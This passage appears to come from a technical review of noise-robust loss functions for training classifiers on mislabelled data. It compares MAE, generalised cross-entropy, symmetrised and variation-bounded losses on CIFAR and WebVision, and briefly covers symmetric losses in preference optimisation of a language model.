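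This account explains why the number of classes matters so much. MAE gives an example the most weight when Δ = 0. If the initial scores are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, which is roughly true of standard networks, the average Δ starts at about −2.6 with ten classes, −5.1 with 100 and −7.4 with 1,000. An example at that average starts with 26% of the maximum weight with ten classes, 2.4% with 100 and 0.24% with 1,000. In most training runs the learning rate falls over time, and with many classes it may approach zero before Δ has risen enough to give the example a useful weight.

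Ou and Zhang checked this by measuring the average update size over a full training run on clean labels. On CIFAR-10, the average was 11 times larger with cross-entropy than with MAE, and both losses worked. On CIFAR-100, it was about 310 times larger, and MAE failed. Smaller updates did not always mean lower accuracy, though. Of two other robust losses on CIFAR-100, the one with the smaller average update reached 60% accuracy, while the other reached 51%.

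Normalised cross-entropy underfits in a different way. Its updates are largest at the start, as with ordinary cross-entropy, but shrink much faster as the network learns. Ou and Zhang show that it acts like cross-entropy with a shrinking weight, plus an extra term that makes the predicted probabilities more uneven. This increases the normalising denominator, which reduces the weight further.

The 2019 paper instead attributed MAE's underfitting to weights that vary too little to separate correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. Ou and Zhang object that MAE also underfits when no examples are mislabelled.

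### Raising the weights at the start

If low initial weights cause the underfitting, raising them should fix it. Ou and Zhang tried two changes to MAE's weight function. One adds a constant to Δ before calculating the weight, and the other multiplies Δ by a constant below 1. Both constants depend on the number of classes and on a setting that the user must tune. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The last column uses human annotators' labels, 40% of which are wrong.

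| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| MAE, shifted | 68.6% | 50.0% | 13.1% | 47.9% |
| MAE, scaled | 71.0% | 60.6% | 24.4% | 54.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 71.3% | 39.9% | 7.6% | – |

Scaled MAE almost matches cross-entropy on clean labels and is far more accurate on noisy ones. WebVision is a large collection of web images that already contains labelling errors. On a 400-class subset of it, MAE reached 0.25% accuracy, exactly the rate of random guessing. Scaled MAE reached 71.9% and cross-entropy 70.2%. These WebVision figures come from single runs.

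Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, tested the same diagnosis with a method called logit bias. During training, they add a constant ε to the labelled class's score before applying softmax, which for MAE is equivalent to Ou and Zhang's shift. They chose ε so that the average p in an untrained network would be about 0.15 regardless of the number of classes, which gives an ε of about 3 for 100 classes and 5.2 for 1,000. To add noise, they assigned random labels to a share of the images.

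| Data set | Loss | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 78.2% | 65.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 84.9% | 80.5% | 74.1% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE, ε = 0.5 | 91.3% | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 75.9% | 63.1% | 46.5% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAE | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAE, ε = 1.5 | 74.8% | 68.3% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
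| CIFAR-100 | MAE, ε = 3 | 76.5% | 61.1% | 44.2% | 26.5% |

On clean CIFAR-100, adding a number to one score raises MAE's accuracy from 7% to 76%, slightly above cross-entropy's. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis because the network, the data and the rest of the loss stay the same.

However, MAE becomes less robust, and at ε = 3 it loses accuracy under noise about as fast as cross-entropy does. Halving ε lowers accuracy by less than two points on clean labels and raises it by about 11 points at 40% noise. Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation tends to give too large an ε.

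The shifted and scaled losses should be somewhat less robust than unmodified MAE, because neither is symmetric with three or more classes. For 100 classes and ε = 3, the values of 1 − p for the 100 possible labels add up to 83 if the network gives every class the same probability, and to nearly 99 if it gives one class almost all the probability. For unmodified MAE the sum is 99 in both cases. Because the sum now varies with the network's output, the effect of the noise no longer cancels exactly.

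In a harder test, Staats and colleagues used WebVision with all 1,000 classes to try three compromise losses that other researchers had designed to train faster than MAE. All three had tolerated noise on CIFAR-10, but on WebVision they reached only 1%, 7% and 13% accuracy, compared with 63% for cross-entropy. Once adjusted for the number of classes, all three exceeded 60%. So a loss that fits well with 100 classes can fail with 1,000, as the weighting account predicts.

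Another way to avoid the slow start is to begin with a pretrained network. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) also reports that MAE fails on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and attributes this to the initial p of about 0.01. One method it tests, which trains an auxiliary network with MAE, improved when that network started from weights learned with cross-entropy.

### Resistance to memorising wrong labels

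The low weight that symmetric losses give to examples with small p has a benefit, because it makes a large network less likely to memorise its training labels, including the random ones. Patel and Sastry tested the robust log loss, a symmetric variant of cross-entropy. It adds a constant α to each probability before taking the logarithm, and compares the result for the labelled class with the average for the other classes. They flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured how often the network agreed with the given labels and with the original, correct ones.

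Early in training, networks trained with cross-entropy agreed more often with the original labels than with the given ones, but they eventually reproduced nearly all the given labels. With the robust log loss, the networks agreed more often with the original labels throughout training. At 20% and 40% noise, this agreement stayed close to the training accuracy the same network reached on clean data. The squared error also led to memorisation, but much less after Patel and Sastry normalised it, which suggests the benefit isn't specific to one formula.

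The results of Staats and colleagues show the same benefit on test images. On CIFAR-10, unmodified MAE is 6 points behind cross-entropy without label noise, but 8 points ahead at 40% noise and 10 points ahead at 60%. On CIFAR-100, MAE is never ahead, because the network learns almost nothing and so gains little from not memorising.

Patel and Sastry explain their results with the symmetry theorem. Because noise preserves the order of the risks, every local minimum of the noisy risk is also a local minimum of the clean risk. This holds for risks averaged over the whole distribution, but a network can still overfit a finite sample, as Olmin and Lindsten found with MAE.

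Ou and Zhang's weights give a better explanation. Correctly labelled photographs of trucks resemble each other and change the network's parameters in similar directions, so the network learns them faster than the mislabelled ones. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong, and p has reached 0.9 for the correctly labelled examples and 0.05 for the others. With cross-entropy, the mislabelled examples have about six times as much total weight as the correct ones. With MAE, the correct examples have almost three times as much as the mislabelled ones. As the network continues to learn from the correct examples, p can fall for the mislabelled ones, which reduces their weight further.

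Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this. At the highest of three symmetric noise levels, the average correctly labelled example had 3.2 times the weight of the average mislabelled one under MAE, but only 0.8 times under cross-entropy. Accuracy was 12 points lower than with clean labels for MAE and 51 points lower for cross-entropy. With human labelling errors, the drops were 10 and 29 points. These figures are from the best of five runs, because an unlucky start can greatly reduce accuracy. They may therefore overstate how well MAE usually does.

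The protection may not last. If p reaches 0.99 for the correct examples and is still 0.05 for the mislabelled ones, the mislabelled ones have three times as much total weight even under MAE. When Ou and Zhang trained on noisy MNIST labels for much longer than usual at a constant learning rate, the network eventually memorised wrong labels with MAE too. They could also make cross-entropy appear robust by only raising or lowering its learning rate. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports the same problem with newer robust losses, whose accuracy rises quickly at first, then stalls or falls in several noisy settings as the network overfits.

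Much of the benefit therefore depends on when training stops. In one experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise and measured accuracy after the last of 100 epochs. MAE reached 74%, compared with 62% for cross-entropy in an earlier study. In their main experiments, they used a larger network and chose the best epoch on noisy held-out data. At the same noise rate, cross-entropy then reached 82% and MAE 67%.

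## Losses that give up some robustness to fit better

MAE learns too slowly when there are many classes, while cross-entropy learns quickly but memorises wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

ℓ = (1 − p^q)/q.

Here p is again the probability of the labelled class, and the user picks q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy. At q = 1, it equals 1 − p, which is half of MAE.

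### The price of a faster start

The gradient with respect to the labelled class's score has size p^q(1 − p). With q = 0.7, it is 0.039 at p = 0.01 and 0.31 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, it is about four times the gradient of the loss 1 − p, but only about a twenty-fifth of the gradient of cross-entropy.

In exchange, the loss is no longer symmetric. Its sum over the K possible labels is lowest, at (K − K^(1−q))/q, when all classes are equally probable, and highest, at (K − 1)/q, when one class has a probability of 1. Symmetric noise therefore doesn't cancel exactly, but the narrow range of the sum limits the harm. Zhang and Sabuncu show that the clean risk of the noisy minimiser exceeds the lowest clean risk by at most

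ρ(K^(1−q) − 1) / [q(K − 1 − ρK)].

This is zero at q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

The bound is easier to judge as an error rate. Suppose some network in the model class gives every correct label a probability of 1, so the lowest clean risk is zero. A misclassified example has p of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least (1 − 0.5^q)/q. Dividing the bound by this minimum loss gives the highest error rate the bound allows. The last column of the table gives this rate for ten classes and 40% noise.

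| q | Gradient at p = 0.01 | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Highest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.99 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.31 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 4% |
| 1 (half of MAE) | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0% |

At 80% noise, the bound for q = 0.7 is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in all their main experiments. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the network trained with their loss reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for cross-entropy and 9.0% for MAE. But on clean CIFAR-10, raising q slowed training and lowered the final accuracy. The loss also did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (76.7% against 80.1%) when 40% of the labels in some classes were switched to a similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile".

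Generalised cross-entropy also loses some of MAE's resistance to memorisation. In the experiment with a small network and 40% noise, it finished at 65% accuracy, compared with 74% for MAE and 62% for cross-entropy. A truncated version reached 79%. It trains on all the examples at first, then repeatedly drops those whose labelled class has a predicted probability below 0.5.

### Pairing two symmetric losses

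Ma and colleagues tried to improve the fit without giving up symmetry. A weighted sum of two symmetric losses is also symmetric, so they paired an "active" loss, which acts only on the labelled class, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes. Their best-known pair is normalised cross-entropy plus reverse cross-entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that reverse cross-entropy is a multiple of MAE.

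Combining normalised cross-entropy with MAE works surprisingly well, given that both losses underfit badly on their own. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-100, MAE alone reached 17% accuracy and the combination reached 68%. One likely reason is that normalised cross-entropy produces its largest updates at the start of training, while MAE produces its largest later, when p is near 0.5.

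Adding MAE also fixes a theoretical flaw in normalised cross-entropy, which can approach its minimum while the network predicts the wrong class. MAE reaches its minimum only when p reaches 1, so the same is true of their sum.

Ye and colleagues' active negative losses (2023) keep this design but replace MAE with a normalised form of "negative" cross-entropy, which lowers the probabilities of the other classes. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the replacement raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.7% on clean labels and from 58.0% to 61.8% at 40% noise.

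### Letting the correct label win by a majority

Asymmetric losses, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, meet a weaker condition than symmetry. A loss is asymmetric if, whenever an image is more likely to receive its correct label than any particular wrong one, the prediction with the lowest average loss over the noisy labels it might receive gives the correct class a probability of 1.

With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong label 8.9%. The best prediction under cross-entropy matches these frequencies, so it gives the correct class a probability of 0.20. That probability rises to 0.62 under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, and to 1 under MAE. Only MAE passes the test, although the correct class has the highest probability under all three losses.

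The difference matters when a model can separate the classes but can't reproduce the noisy probabilities, as with linear rules on Long and Servedio's data sets. If a linear rule classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights brings the probability it gives each correct class as close to 1 as we like. Under an asymmetric loss, scaling up the weights in this way also minimises the noisy risk.

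But the asymmetry condition applies to each image separately. If no model in the class can classify every image correctly, training must accept errors on some images to get others right, and asymmetry does not guarantee that noise leaves this choice unchanged. Symmetric losses keep their guarantee against symmetric noise even then. Asymmetric losses therefore tolerate more kinds of noise, but only if the model class is rich enough.

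### Bounding how much the slope varies

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to build asymmetric losses. For a loss that depends only on p, it defines the variation ratio v as the loss's steepest slope divided by its shallowest, for p between 0 and 1. MAE is a straight line, so its ratio is 1. Cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 have infinite ratios because their slopes grow without limit as p approaches 0.

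They then modify common losses to make v finite. Variation cross-entropy is −ln(p + a), whose slope runs from 1/a to 1/(1 + a), so v = (1 + a)/a. Variation exponential loss is a^(−p), which gives v = a.

The first use of v is to measure how far a loss is from symmetry. If we scale the loss so that its shallowest slope is 1, its sum over all labels varies by at most v − 1. Under symmetric noise, the clean risk of the noisy minimiser therefore exceeds the lowest clean risk by at most

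ρ(v − 1) / [(1 − ρ)K − 1].

For the CIFAR-10 setting of a = 4, v is 1.25. The bound is then 0.02 at 40% noise and 0.2 at 80% noise. On this scale, a misclassified example has a loss at least 0.5 above the minimum.

Second, v can be compared with a threshold. The loss is asymmetric if v is no larger than the share of the correct label divided by the share of the most common wrong label. For ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the threshold is 0.20/0.089 = 2.25, so a ratio of 1.25 is well below it. On Long and Servedio's data with a third of the labels flipped, the threshold is 2. Variation cross-entropy with a = 2 has a ratio of 1.5, so a linear rule that minimised it would make no errors on either of their sets.

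Uneven noise is harder to handle. Suppose that 40% of each class's labels change to one particular wrong class. The threshold is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the ratio in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 setting, a = 0.4, is above it at 3.5. The best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.68 instead of 1. Their excess-risk bound for such noise is 10, but the loss can't vary by more than 1.75, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their loss still reached 51% accuracy in this test, against 42% for cross-entropy, but these theorems can't explain the improvement.

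Wang and colleagues usually add normalised cross-entropy to their losses, which improves the fit. On CIFAR-100, this raises the accuracy of variation cross-entropy from 65.4% to 69.3% at 20% label noise but lowers it from 33.0% to 30.2% at 80%.

### Making any loss symmetric by subtraction

Ma and colleagues made losses symmetric by division. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do it by subtraction:

symmetrised loss under label k = loss under label k − average loss over all K labels.

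The K new values add up to zero. The part the formula removes is the same for every label. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that every loss splits into a symmetric part and a label-independent part in only one way, apart from constants.

For cross-entropy the result is very simple. Its value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials minus the labelled class's score. The logarithm doesn't depend on the label, so it disappears and leaves

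average of all the scores − score of the labelled class.

With two classes, this loss is half the difference between the wrong score and the right one, which is the unhinged loss up to scale and shift. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, apart from scale, shift and trivial cases, it is the only convex symmetric loss for several classes that treats all classes alike and never increases as the labelled class's score rises. They also show that other smooth symmetric losses of this kind approximate it when all scores are nearly equal, provided their slope there isn't zero.

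Like the two-class version, this loss has no lower bound, so in most of their experiments they rescale each vector of scores to length 1. The loss stays symmetric after rescaling because the K values add up to zero for any scores.

They also propose two losses that lie between the unhinged loss and MAE. SGCE is the symmetrised form of generalised cross-entropy. It approaches the unhinged loss as q approaches 0 and is equivalent to MAE at q = 1. The other loss, α-MAE, is

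(1 − α) × unhinged loss + αK(1 − p).

The factor K gives both parts the same slope when all scores are equal, so α changes only how strongly the loss curves. The matching slope removes the small initial gradient that slows MAE down. With scores of length 1, p can't rise above 0.24 for ten classes or 0.027 for 100, so the MAE part stays nearly linear in the scores. The predicted class can still be right, but these values of p shouldn't be read as probabilities.

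*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, published two months later, proposes nearly the same formula. Its first construction, target separation, takes the loss under the given label and subtracts a times the sum of the losses under the other labels. When a = 1/(K − 1), this is Lemire Paquin and colleagues' formula multiplied by K/(K − 1), so it is symmetric.

Subtracting a small fraction a of the other labels' loss allows an asymmetric loss to have a steeper slope at low p, where MAE learns too slowly. For ten classes and 80% noise, a = 0 gives Wang and colleagues' threshold of 2.25 for the ratio of slopes, while a = 1/30 raises the threshold to 2.96.

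The second construction, binary reduction, compares the labelled class with each other class in turn. If the labelled class has probability p and the other class has probability r, it applies a two-class loss to the share p/(p + r), then averages the results over the other classes. The averaged loss is symmetric exactly when the two-class loss is. For example, if the two-class loss is one minus the share, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give losses of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.77 under the three labels, which add up to 1.5. Equal probabilities give a loss of 0.5 under each label, which also adds up to 1.5.

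This construction avoids MAE's slow start. When all classes are equally probable, every share is 1/2 however many classes there are, so the gradient on the labelled score is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for 1 − p with 100 classes.

The paper's final losses, BEF and BQF, are weighted sums of the two constructions. The curve that sets the slope is exponential in BEF and quadratic in BQF. On human-labelled CIFAR-100, target separation alone did poorly throughout training, and mixtures did much better. That fits the calculation above, although the paper gives a different reason for comparing pairs. It suggests that mislabelled images from one class share misleading features, which raise the probabilities of several wrong classes at once.

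### Accuracy with and without noise

All three papers report results for a ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100. Their training settings differ, so the figures are comparable only within each block. Each figure is the mean of three runs. In the last column, human annotators supplied the labels, 40% of which are wrong. "NCE" stands for normalised cross-entropy.

| Tested by | Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise | Human labels |
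|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% | – |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% | – |
| | NCE + MAE | 68.2% | 58.0% | 25.7% | 54.3% |
| | Active negative | 70.7% | 61.8% | 28.1% | 56.4% |
| | Unhinged | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% | 54.3% |
| | SGCE | 74.6% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 56.3% |
| | α-MAE | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 59.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 71.0% | 38.0% | 8.0% | 49.3% |
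| | Generalised cross-entropy | 64.1% | 58.0% | 19.8% | 50.1% |
| | Active negative | 70.3% | 61.7% | 28.1% | 56.4% |
| | NCE + variation cross-entropy | 72.5% | 64.8% | 30.2% | 57.4% |
| | NCE + variation exponential | 73.2% | 65.4% | 31.4% | 58.3% |
| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* | Cross-entropy | 71.4% | 40.0% | 7.8% | 49.7% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6% | 57.5% | 20.8% | 51.6% |
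| | Active negative | 70.4% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 56.8% |
| | BEF | 71.9% | 64.6% | 32.8% | – |
| | BQF | 71.5% | 64.6% | 29.8% | 59.8% |

In the first block, no robust loss matches cross-entropy on clean labels. The unhinged loss comes closest, 2.6 points behind, which is much better than its results with linear rules would suggest. A network can learn features for which an average is a good classifier, whereas a linear rule must use fixed features.

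α-MAE gives up 3.3 points on clean labels and gains 18 points at 40% noise. If accuracy changed linearly in between, it would overtake cross-entropy at about 6% noise. With ten classes the cost is smaller still. On CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 92.6% for α-MAE and 93.5% for cross-entropy on clean labels, and 88.2% and 69.7% at 40% noise. Generalised cross-entropy equals cross-entropy on the clean images there but reaches only 74.3% at 40% noise.

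In the other two blocks, the newest losses beat cross-entropy even on clean labels, probably because cross-entropy was poorly tuned. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the strength of the weight penalty (weight decay) separately for each loss, and their cross-entropy result is about six points higher than in the other papers, with the same type of network and learning-rate schedule. They picked the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have helped more. The newer losses might also improve with tuning, but neither of the other papers tests this.

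On human labels, the best losses beat cross-entropy by 9 or 10 points, compared with about 25 points at 40% symmetric noise. People tend to confuse similar classes, so their mistakes only loosely resemble random flips. Generalised cross-entropy gains one or two points on human labels.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss

All three papers report large improvements over cross-entropy under heavy noise, and the choice of settings is unlikely to account for them. The ranking among robust losses is much less certain.

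Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 tests with retuned settings and a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for 95% of training, then divides it by ten. At 80% noise, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy rose from 21.5% to 38.5%. That 17-point gain is larger than any newer loss's lead over it under the old schedule. SGCE still did better, at 43.9%. At 40% noise, however, generalised cross-entropy reached 64.1%, close to the 64.4% to 66.7% of the three losses in their paper. On clean labels, generalised cross-entropy still trailed cross-entropy, with 67% against 75%.

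Another concern is how researchers choose settings. Wang and colleagues use different values for each data set and don't describe a validation set. They weight their variation-bounded losses five to ten times as heavily as normalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but only a fifth as heavily on CIFAR-100. The paper on base functions mostly keeps the same settings across noise types, which is a fairer test. Tuning BEF for one type of uneven noise on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 84.0%, a larger gain than the one-point lead it had held over the best earlier loss in that test.

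Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned each loss on a tenth of the training data at 80% symmetric noise and used the same settings at every other noise rate. They don't say whether the labels in that tenth were clean. Clean labels would have made tuning much easier, because on noisy labels at that rate a true difference of five points between two networks shrinks to about one, and sampling error on 5,000 images is roughly a third of a point for each network. Zhang and Sabuncu corrupted their validation labels along with the rest, so their results are achievable without any clean labels.

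Many of the reported differences are also too small to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, BQF beats the best earlier loss by half a point, but the standard deviation between runs is about two points for both.

Comparisons on WebVision, the collection of mislabelled web images, depend heavily on who trained the older losses. On a 50-class subset, Wang and colleagues report 69.7% for variation cross-entropy and 59.4% for generalised cross-entropy, the latter taken from Ye and colleagues' 2023 paper. Generalised cross-entropy reached 69.9% when it was tested again in the base-functions paper, 2.2 points behind BEF. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 74.0% for SGCE, but its lead can't be credited to the loss alone, because their figures for the older losses are identical to those of Ye and colleagues and they trained SGCE with a different batch size and learning rate.

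The gains are smallest on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with natural labelling errors. Wang and colleagues report 68.1% accuracy for cross-entropy and 70.1% for their best loss, and BEF beats cross-entropy by a similar margin.

Methods that change more than the loss can do considerably better. DivideMix treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. On human-labelled CIFAR-100 it reached 71.1%, and 71.9% after Wang and colleagues replaced its cross-entropy with variation cross-entropy. These figures come from the best epoch and those in the table from the last, which probably explains only part of the gap of more than ten points.

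### A test on human preferences

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* tests symmetric losses in training a language model to prefer one of two responses. It replaces the logistic loss used in direct preference optimisation, the standard method, with the sigmoid or ramp loss. The paper trains a small model, Llama-3.2 3B, on 20,000 examples from each of two preference data sets, after swapping up to 40% of the preferences at random. Another language model then judges whether the trained model's responses are more helpful than reference responses.

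| Data set | Loss | Win rate, no added noise | Win rate, 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Logistic | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH | Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Logistic | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss performs better even without added noise, perhaps because the original preferences already contain errors. The unhinged loss did worse in a preliminary test, in which a network learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. On clean labels it reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. The language-model experiments did not include the unhinged loss.

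The paper also argues that unequal error rates are harmless here, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. This is true for annotators who favour whichever response comes first, if the order is random. If annotators instead favour responses from a particular model, the error rate depends on the pair, and even a symmetric loss no longer cancels the noise exactly.
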